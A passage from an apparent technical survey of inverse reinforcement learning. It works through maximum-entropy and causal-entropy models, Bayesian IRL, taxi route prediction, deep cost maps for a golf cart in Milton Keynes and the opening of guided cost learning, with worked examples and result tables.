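People choose routes for many reasons besides speed. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* cites earlier research in which only 35% of 2,517 routes taken by 102 drivers were the fastest according to a commercial route planner. In the paper's own survey, 21 students who drove regularly chose among seven routes between two familiar places. Under each of six conditions, such as rush hour or fresh snow, no route was the favourite of more than eight students. Four online mapping services recommended three different routes between the same two places.

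For the main study, Ziebart and colleagues used GPS loggers to record 25 Yellow Cab drivers for 12 weeks, covering over 100,000 miles in more than 3,000 hours. The drivers had driven taxis for between one month and 40 years, with a median of nine years. Software matched the noisy position readings to the road map and split them into about 13,000 trips wherever the taxi stopped for long enough. The ends of trips were hard to identify because a taxi letting out a passenger looks much like one waiting at a long red light. The researchers discarded about 30% of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy. They used a fifth of the rest for training and kept 7,403 trips for testing.

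The map had more than 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 transitions between them as actions. Its dynamics were deterministic, since a driver who turns left ends up on the road to the left. Each trip had its own destination, but a single set of weights covered all trips and drivers. The 22 features were the miles driven on each type of road, in each speed class and on roads with each number of lanes, plus the number of turns of each kind. To save time, the researchers summed over a fixed set of reasonably good paths instead of every path below some length.

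Each method predicted the route of a test trip from its origin and destination. The table gives the average percentage of the distance that the predicted and real routes shared, and the percentage of trips for which they shared at least 90% of the distance. For the two models that assign probabilities, it also gives the average log-probability of the real route.

| Method | Average overlap | Trips with 90% overlap | Log-probability |
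|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest estimated time | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action-level noise, likeliest path | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-level noise, cheapest path | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

Maximum entropy came first on every measure, and the differences were statistically significant. Its overlap with the real routes was 6.4 percentage points higher than the fastest-time planner's and 3.5 points higher than maximum margin planning's. The best action-level result was only about one point lower, so most of the gain over the fastest-time planner came from learning costs that allow for noise, which both models do. The choice of noise model had a larger effect on the probabilities. Maximum entropy's log-probability was 1.06 higher than the action-level model's, so it gave the real route nearly three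 times the probability in the geometric average.

The learned weights have no natural unit, so the researchers converted them to seconds by fixing interstate driving at 65 miles per hour, or about 55 seconds per mile. Each road segment adds a cost of 1.4 seconds whatever its length, which counts against routes made up of many short roads. Each kind of turn and a mile of each type of road also have a cost in seconds. The weights describe the drivers' collective trade-offs as far as 22 features can express them, so an individual driver's dislike of a particular bridge can only appear as noise.

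### Predicting turns and destinations

*Navigate Like a Cabbie* used the same recordings with many more features. It added accidents, congestion and closures from a live traffic service, separate weights for times of day and days of the week, and a feature for every road segment. A penalty on large weights stopped the segment features from overfitting to the training trips. The average overlap rose to 82.6%, and 61.0% of predictions matched the real route on at least 90% of the distance. Part of the improvement may come from the larger training set, since this study trained on 80% of the trips and the main study on 20%.

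The study then predicted what a driver would do at the next junction, given the destination. On 55,725 decisions, random guessing was right 46.4% of the time. The cost model was right 91.0% of the time without the traffic and time features and 93.2% with them. The study compared it with Markov models, which predict the most common choice drivers made before at the same junction in similar circumstances. The best of these, which defined the circumstances by the last five road segments, scored 86.2%.

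The Markov models did worse when they had more information about the destination. The lookup scored 85.8% when the researchers ignored the destination, but only 59.3% when they divided the map into four million cells and used only past trips to the same cell, because there were few such trips. This is the weakness of behaviour cloning, whose simplest form is a lookup table. The cost model can use the exact destination because it plans a route there using weights it learned from all the other trips.

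The same model can also work out where a driver is going. Suppose the driver has travelled from A to B so far. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a destination d is proportional to

(Z from B to d ÷ Z from A to d) × prior probability of d

If the driver has been heading towards d, the best remaining paths from B have a much lower cost than those from A, so the ratio is large. It is small if the driver has been heading away. After 10% of a trip, the maximum-entropy method had an average error of 6.7 kilometres, compared with 7.7 for the best version of Predestination, a system which assumes that drivers take efficient routes, and 9.3 for the best Markov model. With 60% of the trip observed, Predestination was slightly more accurate, at 4.5 kilometres against 4.7, but at 90% it was less accurate again. Taxi drivers are a hard test because they go to many more places than most people do.

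### Noise at every junction

The action-level model in the taxi comparison came from Bayesian IRL. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that the expert makes a fresh noisy choice in each state:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(−α Q*(s, a))

Here Q*(s, a) is the expected total cost of taking action a and acting optimally from then on, and α has the same role as β. Ramachandran and Amir use rewards instead of costs, so their version has no minus sign. The maximum-entropy model also gives a probability for each action, and the two formulas differ only in how they value the state s′ that the action leads to. Maximum entropy uses −ln Z(s′), which accounts for every path from s′, while Ramachandran and Amir's model uses only the cost of the best path.

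Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally good paths from A to B, like those above. In the action-level model, the road to M and the direct road each get half the probability because their best paths are equally good. The two paths through M share their half, so the three paths get 50%, 25% and 25% instead of a third each. On the return trip from B to A, the action-level probabilities change, although the paths are the same. Researchers working on language models at the time already knew this effect as label bias. It gives too little probability to paths through places with many branches and too much to paths through places with few.

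The bias can even make the worst path the most likely. Suppose path 3 now costs 2.3, the other two still cost 2, and α = 1.

| Path | Equal costs, path-level noise | Equal costs, action-level noise | Path 3 dearer, path-level noise | Path 3 dearer, action-level noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 25% | 36% | 29% |
| 2 | 33% | 25% | 36% | 29% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 27% | 43% |

If a person mostly took path 1 or path 2, each about equally often, an action-level fit would have to set costs that counteract the branching. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2009) point out in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control* that the likelihood can also have several peaks, which makes fitting harder.

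Path-level noise can still predict people's choices poorly. If paths 1 and 2 run along opposite sides of the same square, most people would probably treat them as one option, and 50/25/25 would then be the better prediction. Bobu and colleagues tried to correct this problem of similar options. The Pittsburgh test routes favoured path-level noise, but they only cover taxis on one city's roads.

### A range of costs instead of one

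Ramachandran and Amir also departed from earlier work by inferring a probability distribution over reward functions rather than a single one. They start with a prior, which gives the probability of each reward function before any behaviour is seen, and update it using the expert's actions. In the resulting posterior, each reward function's probability is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the observed actions under it. In one of their examples, a world with four states, at least three quite different reward functions explain the same policy, and the posterior assigns probability to all of them.

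In the earlier example with two routes, eight of the ten trips were long. With β = 1 and a flat prior on w, the posterior probability that w lies between about 1.3 and 4.2 is 90%. Eighty long trips in a hundred would narrow that range to about 2.0 to 2.8, with nearly the same best estimate. In a room where the detour around the laptop adds 2 units of length, the best estimate of 2.39 would send the robot on the detour, but there is about a one in four chance that w is below 2 and the person would prefer the shorter route. A robot that accounts for this uncertainty could ask the person before carrying the cup.

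If the robot has to act without asking, the best policy on average is the optimal policy for the mean of the posterior, as Ramachandran and Amir proved. Their proof works because a fixed policy's value is linear in the rewards, so its average value over the posterior equals its value under the mean rewards. In this example the mean is about 2.6, so the robot goes round.

An engineer can also use the prior to encode outside knowledge, for instance that only a few states carry rewards or that similar states carry similar ones. Ramachandran and Amir showed that Ng and Russell's linear program, which prefers small and sparse rewards, picks the most probable reward under one such prior when the expert's policy is complete and optimal. Their own algorithm takes a random walk through the possible rewards, visiting each in proportion to its posterior probability. To avoid solving the forward problem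 from scratch for each new reward, it keeps its current policy until it reaches a reward for which that policy is no longer optimal, then repairs the policy, usually in only a few steps. On random worlds of 10 to 1,000 states with simulated suboptimal experts, its estimates were closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's method.

Random walks of this kind become too slow in large problems, and for years most Bayesian IRL work was on small ones. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead fit an approximate posterior with a neural network. The network describes a bell-shaped distribution over the optimal values Q* rather than over rewards. Rewards can be computed from Q* in one step, by subtracting the discounted value of the best next action, whereas computing Q* from rewards requires solving the forward problem.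 The method therefore never has to plan inside its training loop.

On 100 random gridworlds of 8 by 8 cells, each with five short demonstrations, the method's 90% intervals contained the true reward in 90.1% of states. An earlier variational method's intervals contained it in only 52.1%, so that method was badly overconfident. The new method also learned Pong and Space Invaders from screen pixels, a first for Bayesian IRL, and scored about as well as a strong method that produces only a single estimate. Its uncertainty was most useful for choosing which demonstrations to request. In a simulated lunar lander, it learned much faster when it chose the starting points of the next demonstrations than when they were random. Using the posterior to avoid bad outcomes helped less. A cautious policy raised the average return in the worst tenth of cases only from 49.0 to 49.7, on a scale where 100 is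 optimal, and lowered the true return from 70.8 to 66.9.

The experts in these gridworlds were simulated using the same action-level noise formula that the method assumes. The good calibration shows that the approximation is accurate when the noise model is right. With human demonstrators, the intervals could be narrow and still miss the true values.

### When outcomes depend on chance

A taxi driver who turns left reaches the road on the left. In many tasks an action can have several outcomes, and the maximum-entropy formula needs to account for that. Ziebart and colleagues multiplied each path's weight by the probability of its chance events:

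P(ξ) ∝ exp(−C(ξ)) × Π P(s′ | s, a)

They presented this as an approximation for cases where chance has little effect on behaviour. Gleave and Toyer show how the formula goes wrong when chance matters, using the example of a sure route to a goal and a risky shortcut.

Suppose the sure route costs 3, while the shortcut has even odds of costing 1 or 100. The sure route has weight e⁻³, or 0.050. The lucky shortcut has weight ½e⁻¹, or 0.184, and the unlucky one has practically none. According to the formula, the person takes the shortcut 79% of the time and is lucky almost every time. No policy could achieve that, because half of all shortcuts end badly whatever the person intends. The shortcut's average cost is 50.5, so a sensible person would take the sure route.

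This error also distorts the inferred costs. When a person always takes the sure route in the demonstrations, raising the cost of the accident from 100 to 1,000 barely helps the method fit that choice, because the unlucky path already has almost no weight. The method can fit the choice only by raising the cost of the lucky shortcut or lowering the cost of the sure route, so it misses the person's actual reason, which is to avoid the risk of an accident.

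*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) describes the fault as an agent that accepts a penalty to ignore the true randomness of the world. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the outcome's probability, here ln 2, or about 0.69, so a lucky shortcut that saves 2 more than offsets it. Another way to see the fault is to split the entropy of a whole path into one part from the person's choices and another from the dynamics. Maximising the sum favours actions with unpredictable results. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls the part from the dynamics "bonus entropy".

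The repair is to maximise only the first part, the causal entropy:

H = E[ −Σₜ ln π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

The word "causal" means that each action may depend on what has happened so far and not on what happens later. A person choosing the shortcut doesn't yet know how it will turn out. The solution again comes from a backward pass, now with a value V(s) for each state:

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

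V(s) = −ln Σₐ exp(−Q(s, a))

π(a | s) = exp(V(s) − Q(s, a))

The 2008 formula differs only in the first line, where it replaces the average over outcomes with −ln Σ P(s′ | s, a) exp(−V(s′)). The best outcome dominates that expression, while the average weights the bad outcome by its full probability. With the average, Q in the example is 3 for the sure route and 50.5 for the shortcut, so the model almost never takes the shortcut. The two versions agree when every action has a single outcome, as in the Pittsburgh model, so the Pittsburgh results are unaffected.

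The gradient is still the model's expected feature counts minus the observed ones, and the worst-case guarantee also holds when the outcomes of chance events become known one at a time. Snoswell and colleagues proved that the original formula gives the distribution closest to the world's dynamics among those that match the feature counts. But that distribution can still depart from the dynamics, which a person has to obey.

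Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey compared the two in a simulated chase, in which three agents moved around a four-by-four grid and their moves sometimes failed. Each agent liked or disliked sharing a cell with each of the others, and the models had to infer these preferences from past moves and predict the next ones. Maximum causal entropy consistently predicted better across six versions of the game. They also used it to learn a controller for hovering a simulated helicopter from five imperfect flights. Under the true cost, the controller was at least as good as the demonstrations and often better. Maximum margin planning did poorly because no cost made the imperfect flights optimal.

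In 2022, Gleave and Toyer called maximum causal entropy the most popular formulation of IRL, and it is still in use. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies it to very large populations, in which each agent responds to the overall behaviour of the rest. But many methods for large robot problems have kept the simpler path formula because it doesn't need the backward pass, even though it assumes that actions have predictable results.

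## Cost maps for driving: replacing hand-made features with a network

The Pittsburgh model could represent a driver's preferences only as a weighted sum of 22 features that the researchers chose. More recordings would have made the weights more precise, but would not have let the model represent any other kind of preference. A group at Oxford removed this limit by using a neural network to compute the cost, first on small artificial grids and then from the laser scans of a vehicle driving around a town.

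### What a weighted sum cannot express

Suppose an electric cart can reach a gate by two routes of equal length. One crosses 12 cells of cobbles, each with a 1-centimetre bump, and the other crosses a single 10-centimetre kerb. The driver takes the cobbles on nine trips out of ten, because small bumps hardly matter but a kerb does.

If the only feature is bump height, with weight w, the cobbles cost 12w and the kerb costs 10w, so any positive w makes the kerb the better route. Maximum-entropy fitting can match the nine trips in ten that take the cobbles, but only with w ≈ −1.10, which makes bumps attractive. On other ground, a robot using this cost would steer towards kerbs.

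The driver's real cost has a threshold, which a straight line through zero cannot reproduce. A weighted sum also can't represent a feature whose effect depends on another feature. If a driver likes to speed except near police cars, speeding should lower the cost on an empty road and raise it near a police car, but a weighted sum uses the same weight for speeding in both places.

An engineer who knows about the threshold can add a feature for bumps above 5 centimetres, and one who knows about the police can add a feature for speeding near them. The cost is then linear in the features again. But someone has to think of the right feature, and even thirty yes-or-no features form 435 pairs and 4,060 triples to consider.

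### Building features automatically

Before LEARCH, Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues had worked on this problem in *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, which extended maximum margin planning to add features during training. When the current cost cannot reproduce the person's path, the algorithm trains a classifier to distinguish the ground under the planner's path from the ground under the person's. It then applies the classifier to every cell of the map and uses the output as a new feature.

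They tried this on a grey aerial photograph, using the brightness of the image and of five blurred copies as the starting features. The best linear cost was almost uniform, so the planner drew nearly straight lines. The boosted version did much better on a region not used in training, and the first feature it built was largely a road detector. It also outperformed a linear cost with extra features designed by hand for these images.

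In a second test, an experienced operator drove a large robot off-road by remote control for several kilometres, which gave 301 short examples. After a few rounds of boosting, the planner's paths were closer to the operator's than those from a cost function that engineers had tuned over weeks of field testing. The comparison appears to use the same examples the method learned from, which favours the learned cost. The method also started from the engineers' features.

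In *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010) proposed a method that, unlike boosting, discards irrelevant features. It builds logical conjunctions, such as "in the right lane and at top speed", from a large collection of simple features, and keeps those relevant to the expert's behaviour. They compared it with earlier methods on a simulated highway. The table gives the results for a "lawful" driver, who does not speed in the right lane.

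| Method | Actions predicted wrongly | Distance from expert's feature expectations | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0% | 0 | 2.41 |
| Feature construction | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.31 |
| Boosting, given one relevant feature at first | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.41 |
| Boosting | 27.2% | 0.113 | 1.07 |
| Maximum margin planning | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.07 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.05 |
| Random | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.05 |

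Ordinary boosting was no better than the linear method because there were too many irrelevant features. When it started with a feature already known to matter, the car's average speed matched the expert's, but the car still sometimes sped in the right lane. Levine and colleagues suggest that boosting struggles because its classifiers use only two paths, while their method uses every state to choose a feature.

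### Gaussian-process costs

In 2011 the same three researchers replaced the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assigns similar values to similar inputs. In *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, the similarity between two states with features x and x′ is

k(x, x′) = σ² exp(−½ Σᵢ λᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²)

Here σ² sets how widely rewards vary, and λᵢ sets how much feature i matters. When λᵢ is zero, two states that differ only in feature i must have the same reward. The algorithm assigns rewards to a limited number of points and interpolates between them. It adjusts these rewards and the λs together to make the demonstrations likely under the maximum-entropy model. A second term in the objective favours simple reward functions.

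They tested it on Objectworld, a grid of 32 by 32 cells scattered with coloured objects. A cell has a positive reward if it is within 3 cells of the first colour and within 2 cells of the second, a negative reward if it is near only the first, and zero reward otherwise. The features are distances to the nearest object of each colour, including colours that have no effect on the reward. With 16 or more demonstrations of eight steps each, the Gaussian process consistently found rewards that worked as well as the true one. The linear method improved with more data but never did as well.

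The police example comes from Levine and colleagues' highway simulator, where the expert drives as fast as possible but stays below double the speed of traffic within two car lengths of a police vehicle. With yes-or-no features, the Gaussian process was only modestly better than earlier methods on the stretch of road it learned from, but far better on new stretches. A wrong cost can therefore look adequate until the robot drives somewhere else. The method did about as well with demonstrations from people as with simulated noisy ones, which they took as a sign that the noise model describes human error reasonably well on this task.

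They chose tasks that are hard for linear costs, and expected linear methods to do about as well when someone already has the right features. Gaussian processes also require a lot of computation. Each training step inverts a matrix with a row for every interpolation point, so doubling the number of points multiplies the computation for that inversion by about eight. A complicated cost function needs many points.

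### A network in place of the weights

Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept the maximum-entropy model but computed the cost with a neural network. A single network with parameters θ takes the features of each map cell s and returns that cell's cost c(s). The time it takes to evaluate a cell does not depend on the number of training demonstrations.

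Training the network needs the gradient of the likelihood with respect to θ. Write μ_D(s) for the average number of times a demonstration visits cell s, and E[μ(s)] for the number the model expects. By the same argument as for feature counts, the derivative with respect to a single cell's cost is the expected number of visits minus the demonstrated number. The chain rule then gives a product of two factors for each cell:

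∂L/∂θ = Σₛ (E[μ(s)] − μ_D(s)) × ∂c(s)/∂θ

The first factor is the gap between expected and demonstrated visits, and it doesn't depend on how the network is built. The second factor is how much each parameter affects that cell's cost, which can be computed with backpropagation, the standard procedure for training networks. For a linear cost, the second factor is the cell's features, so the formula reduces to the feature-count rule used in Pittsburgh.

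A network with a single hidden unit is enough for the cobbles and the kerb. It gives a cell with bump height h a cost of v × max(0, h − b), and learns both the slope v and the threshold b. Starting at v = 1 and b = 0, the cobbles cost 12 and the kerb 10, so the model predicts that the driver takes the cobbles on 12% of trips, while the driver actually takes them on 90%. The first factor is therefore −0.78 for each of the 12 cobbled cells and +0.78 for the kerb.

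Raising b by one unit lowers the cost of every cell above the threshold by v, so the second factor for b is −1 in all 13 cells. Multiplying and adding gives a gradient of 8.6 for b, and the same calculation gives −1.6 for v. A step of size 0.1 raises b to 0.86 and lowers v to 0.84. The total cost is now 1.4 for the cobbles and 7.7 for the kerb, so the model nearly always takes the cobbles, and further steps reduce how often it does so to 90%.

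The extra flexibility also lets more cost functions fit the same demonstrations. A threshold of 5 with a slope of 0.44 fits the ten trips perfectly, and so does a threshold of 2 with a slope of 0.27. The first pair gives a 4-centimetre bump a cost of zero, while the second gives it a cost of 0.55. The driver never met such a bump, so we can't tell from the demonstrations which pair is right.

In each round of training, the algorithm runs the network over the map to get costs, then computes the expected visits with a backward and a forward pass, as in the Pittsburgh work. It backpropagates the difference between the expected and demonstrated visits through the network. The algorithm still needs a model of the dynamics. Unlike with the linear method, the likelihood is no longer guaranteed to have a single peak, so the result can depend on the starting parameters.

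### Two test grids

Wulfmeier and his co-authors first tested a small network with two hidden layers on Objectworld. Their demonstrations came from the optimal policy with 30% of its actions replaced by random ones. They scored each method by how much reward a robot would lose by planning with the learned cost instead of the true one. The linear method did badly. The network matched the Gaussian process but needed more demonstrations, and it was slightly more prone to overfitting when they added irrelevant colours.

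A second grid, Binaryworld, is designed to be harder. Every cell is randomly red or blue, and its nine features are the colours of the cells in the 3 by 3 block around it. The reward is positive if exactly four of the nine are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. A single feature gives little information about the reward, because the reward depends on how many of the nine cells are blue.

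A linear reward can't rise at four and fall at five. A Gaussian process assigns similar rewards to blocks that differ in one cell, but here changing one cell can turn the best block into the worst. It therefore needs demonstrations covering most of the 512 possible blocks, and with fewer it produced a map that was too smooth. Choi and Kim's method, in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also builds features from conjunctions, and it fails here because, as Wulfmeier and colleagues point out, it would need a separate conjunction for each block.

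A network can represent this reward compactly. If n is the number of blue cells,

max(0, n − 3) − 3 max(0, n − 4) + 3 max(0, n − 5) − max(0, n − 6)

equals 1 when n is 4, −1 when n is 5, and 0 for every other count, so four hidden units suffice. In the experiment, the network reconstructed the reward map accurately from 128 demonstrations and did much better than all three alternatives, including on new grids.

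They then removed the designed features. The raw input gave only the object or colour in each cell, so the network had to compute distances and counts itself. It used convolutions, filters that compute each cell's value from a small patch around it and apply the same weights everywhere. The network had five layers, with 3 by 3 filters in the first two. It needed more demonstrations to approach the performance of the version with designed features. It could not have done better than that version on these grids, because the true reward was computed from exactly those features. Real sensor data has no such perfect features, so a network could in principle gain more there by learning its own.

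### Driving around Milton Keynes

The Oxford group applied the method to real driving in Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner's *Watch This* (2016). Wulfmeier's *Efficient Supervision for Robot Learning via Imitation, Simulation, and Adaptation* (2018) gives the fullest account. Over a year, 13 people drove a modified golf cart along the footpaths and cycle lanes of Milton Keynes, England. They covered more than 120 kilometres, and the researchers cut the recorded drives into over 25,000 overlapping trajectories of 12 to 15 metres each.

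Software projected readings from two laser scanners onto a grid 25 metres across, with cells of 25 centimetres. For each cell, it recorded the mean height of the points, the variance of their height, and whether the cell was visible to the scanners. The network took these three numbers per cell and produced a cost for each of the 10,000 cells. The costs cover only where to drive and don't account for speed or moving people.

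The researchers compared this with a hand-made cost map, which marks cells with a large height variance as obstacles, enlarges them by the size of the cart, and treats unseen ground as impassable. They tried three networks. The standard network stacks convolutions. The pooling network also keeps only the strongest signal in each small area, so it can use information from a wider region but loses exact positions. The multi-scale network runs both kinds of processing in parallel.

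The researchers had no true cost map to compare the maps against, so they measured how well each map predicted the drivers' paths and whether it could separate human-driven paths from artificial ones they had drawn through obstacles. For each network, they set the cost threshold so that it accepted none of the colliding paths in the validation set. The hand-made map, designed to be cautious, also accepted none.

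| Cost map | Negative log-likelihood | Distance from drivers' paths | Driveable paths rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made | 78.13 | 0.284 | 44.1% |
| Standard network | 69.35 | 0.221 | 47.1% |
| Pooling network | 69.73 | 0.230 | 100% |
| Multi-scale network | 65.39 | 0.200 | 20.6% |

Lower is better in every column. All three networks predicted people's driving better than the hand-made map, as expected, since they were trained to do so. Only the multi-scale network was also better at recognising safe paths, rejecting less than half as many as the hand-made map. A cost can predict where people drive and still be wrong about ground they avoid. The pooling network had almost the same likelihood as the standard network, but it was useless at the safe threshold.

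The researchers also tested the effect of a small calibration error by tilting the assumed angle of one scanner by 1 degree. This made flat ground look uneven, so the hand-made map filled with false obstacles and rejected 97.1% of driveable paths. The multi-scale network rejected 52.5%, which is still a heavy loss. Wulfmeier attributes the difference to the network's ability to learn which patterns in the data are real obstacles, provided the input still distinguishes them.

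### Ground that nobody drives on

The method's weakness is that it gets no error from cells that neither the drivers nor the model's predicted paths visit. Both visit counts are zero there, so the first factor in the gradient is zero too, whatever cost the network has given the cell. A straight path of 13 metres crosses about 52 of the 10,000 cells. *Incorporating Human Domain Knowledge into Large Scale Cost Function Learning* (Wulfmeier, Rao and Posner, 2016) contrasts this with training a network to label images, where every pixel supplies an error.

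The network has to estimate the cost of unvisited ground from how closely it resembles ground nearer the path. Laser points also spread out with distance, so the same wall looks different far from the cart. The resulting maps were grainy and showed obstacles that did not exist. Hazards such as stairs are a particular concern because they rarely appear near a driven path, and the only evidence that stairs are impassable is that people never drive on them.

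Cutting the recordings into short pieces introduced another error. All the learned maps showed obstacles starting about 13 metres away, roughly where the demonstrations stopped. The model's predicted paths ran further than the recorded ones, so training raised the cost of distant ground. Wulfmeier and his co-authors treat this as a safety feature, since the length of the recordings sets how far out the robot relies on its sensors. But the high cost comes from where the researchers cut the data. The drivers weren't avoiding that ground, and usually drove on it a few seconds later.

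The remedy was to pretrain the network to reproduce the hand-made map's cost in every cell, which gave it an error signal everywhere, and then train it on the demonstrations as before. In the second stage, the researchers used small steps and stopped early so that the network would not forget what it had learned in the first. The group's 2017 journal paper, *Large-scale cost function learning for path planning using deep inverse reinforcement learning*, describes the procedure as refining a manually designed cost map.

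| Cost map | Negative log-likelihood | Distance from drivers' paths |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made | 56.40 | 0.286 |
| Network without pretraining | 47.54 | 0.218 |
| Network with pretraining | 46.77 | 0.182 |

The researchers used shorter trajectories here, so the results are not comparable with those in the earlier table. Pretraining improved the likelihood by less than 2% and brought predicted paths about 17% closer to the real ones. Neither measure is very informative about unvisited ground. In the more relevant test, with colliding paths, pretraining made the network considerably less likely to accept a bad path. Its precision approached that of the hand-made map, and it recognised far more of the driveable paths.

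The evidence is thinner for rare hazards. Wulfmeier and colleagues show one example each of stairs, bollards, grass, an underpass and a slope, and judge the maps by eye. Several of these are also difficult for the hand-made map, whose height rule can reject a gentle slope, accept stairs, and classify the ceiling of an underpass as an obstacle. The pretrained network rated the slope passable and the stairs impassable, so the second stage of training had corrected some of its initial errors. This stage can correct an error only where the drivers' paths or the model's predictions reach the feature or something that looks like it, and elsewhere the cost still comes largely from the engineer's rules.

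The Oxford network returns one number per cell and doesn't indicate whether thousands of trips or none support it. A Gaussian process also gives a variance, which is large for states unlike any it has learned from. Levine and colleagues suggested using this variance to plan cautiously around such states, or to ask the expert for demonstrations there, but did not test either idea.

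## A robot arm placing dishes and pouring: guided cost learning

The Pittsburgh and Oxford models computed Z, the sum over all trajectories, by passing totals across a map whose moves the researchers knew in advance. That doesn't work for a robot arm sliding a plate into a dish rack. The arm's controller sets the torque, or turning force, at each of seven joints, and the resulting motion depends on friction, the plate's weight and whatever the plate touches. Nobody has an accurate formula for this motion, and even with one, the sum would take too much computation. The arm's state in this task has 32 dimensions, so dividing each into ten intervals gives 10³² cells, compared with 10,000 in the Milton Keynes grid.

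*Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) replaced the sum with an estimate based on the arm's own attempts at the task. The method learns a neural-network cost and a controller together from a few dozen human demonstrations.

### Earlier ways round the sum

One way to avoid the sum is to look only at the neighbourhood of each demonstration, as Levine and Koltun (2012) did in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*. They assume that the demonstration lies near the bottom of a valley in the cost, treat the valley as a quadratic bowl, and use the known formula for the integral of exp(−C) over such a bowl. Statisticians call this the Laplace approximation. If the person chooses a single number u, and the cost there has slope g and curvature h, it gives

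ln P(u) ≈ −g²/(2h) + ½ ln h − ½ ln 2π

The first term is highest when the slope is zero, so that no small change would have lowered the cost. The second is higher when the cost curves upward more sharply. Suppose the cost is ½wx², where x is a car's distance from the lane centre, and the driver is half a metre off. Then the slope is g = 0.5w, the curvature is h = w, and the formula peaks at w = 4. A larger w would make a half-metre deviation less likely, and so would a smaller one, because it would spread the probability over positions further out.

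A real demonstration consists of many such numbers, so g becomes a vector and h a matrix, but the reasoning is the same. The person need not have found the best trajectory overall. Levine and Koltun give the example of a skilled driver who takes every turn perfectly on a poor route. Their method can still learn from this driver because it checks only whether small changes would have improved the driving. But g and h describe how the cost responds to the person's actions, which depends on the dynamics, so the method still needs a dynamics model.

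Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011) removed that need in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm runs a policy many times and uses the resulting trajectories to stand in for all possible ones. A trajectory ξ turns up in this sample with probability D(ξ)π(ξ), where D is the probability that the world responds as it did and π is the probability that the policy chose those actions. In their version of the noisy-optimiser model, the person produces ξ with probability proportional to D(ξ)U(ξ)exp(−C(ξ)), where U is the probability of the same actions under some baseline policy. To correct for how it collected the sample, the algorithm weights each trajectory by the ratio of the two:

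U(ξ)/π(ξ) × exp(−C(ξ))

D is the only part that involves the dynamics, and it cancels. The algorithm never needs the value of D because the sample was produced in the real world and already reflects the dynamics.

The benefit showed on a 50-by-50 grid where 30% of moves failed. Maximum-entropy IRL failed to infer the large reward at the goal because its learned model of the dynamics was inaccurate, and its policy earned an average reward of zero. Relative-entropy IRL recovered rewards similar to the true ones from ten demonstrations and ten random trajectories. Boularias and colleagues then tried a simulated version of ball-in-a-cup, a toy where the player swings a ball on a string into a cup. The reward learned from ten recorded human movements and 1,000 sampled trajectories led to a catch every time. However, the designers had supplied 290 features, including a group that recorded whether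 the ball was in the cup. Each test also started from a recorded human movement that the researchers had altered slightly so that the ball missed the cup.

In *Learning Objective Functions for Manipulation*, Kalakrishnan, Pastor and colleagues (2013) also used samples, but drew them from near the demonstrations. They learned which of many arm postures a person prefers for the same hand position, as well as costs for planning whole grasping movements. In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Inverse Optimal Control*, a person teaches the robot by moving its arm into a good posture for picking up a torch.

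Both methods keep the sampling distribution fixed, which matters when a robot arm has to place a plate in a rack. Random torques on the arm's seven joints make it flail, and almost none of the resulting trajectories put the plate in a slot. Samples close to the demonstrations include good trajectories but few instructive mistakes. Aghasadeghi and Bretl had already tried changing the sample during training in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Spaces with Path Integrals* (2011). After each update of the cost, they computed the best trajectory under the new cost and added it to the sample, much as Abbeel and Ng added a new policy in each round.

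### Estimating Z from a sample

Guided cost learning keeps the maximum-entropy model from the taxi study, with β = 1. It estimates Z from M trajectories that the robot has actually performed:

Z ≈ (1/M) Σⱼ exp(−C(ξⱼ)) / q(ξⱼ)

Here q(ξⱼ) is the probability (strictly, the probability density) that the robot's controller produces trajectory ξⱼ. Dividing by q corrects for the controller producing some trajectories more often than others. This technique is called importance sampling, and each term in the sum is the trajectory's importance weight.

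Suppose three sampled trajectories have costs of 1, 2 and 4, and the controller produces them with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

| Cost | exp(−cost) | Probability of sampling it | Importance weight | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.2 | 1.839 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.3 | 0.451 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.5 | 0.037 | 0.02 |

Averaging the weights gives an estimate of 0.78 for Z. If these three trajectories were the only ones possible, the true value would be 0.52, so three samples are too few for a good estimate. Ten samples in which the trajectories appear in the expected proportions, two, three and five times, give exactly 0.52. If we didn't divide by q, those ten samples would give the lowest-cost trajectory 60% of the total weight instead of the correct 71%.

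Training the network needs only the gradient. For parameters θ and N demonstrations, the gradient of the negative log-likelihood, which training tries to lower, is

(1/N) Σᵢ ∂C(ξᵢ)/∂θ − Σⱼ ρⱼ ∂C(ξⱼ)/∂θ

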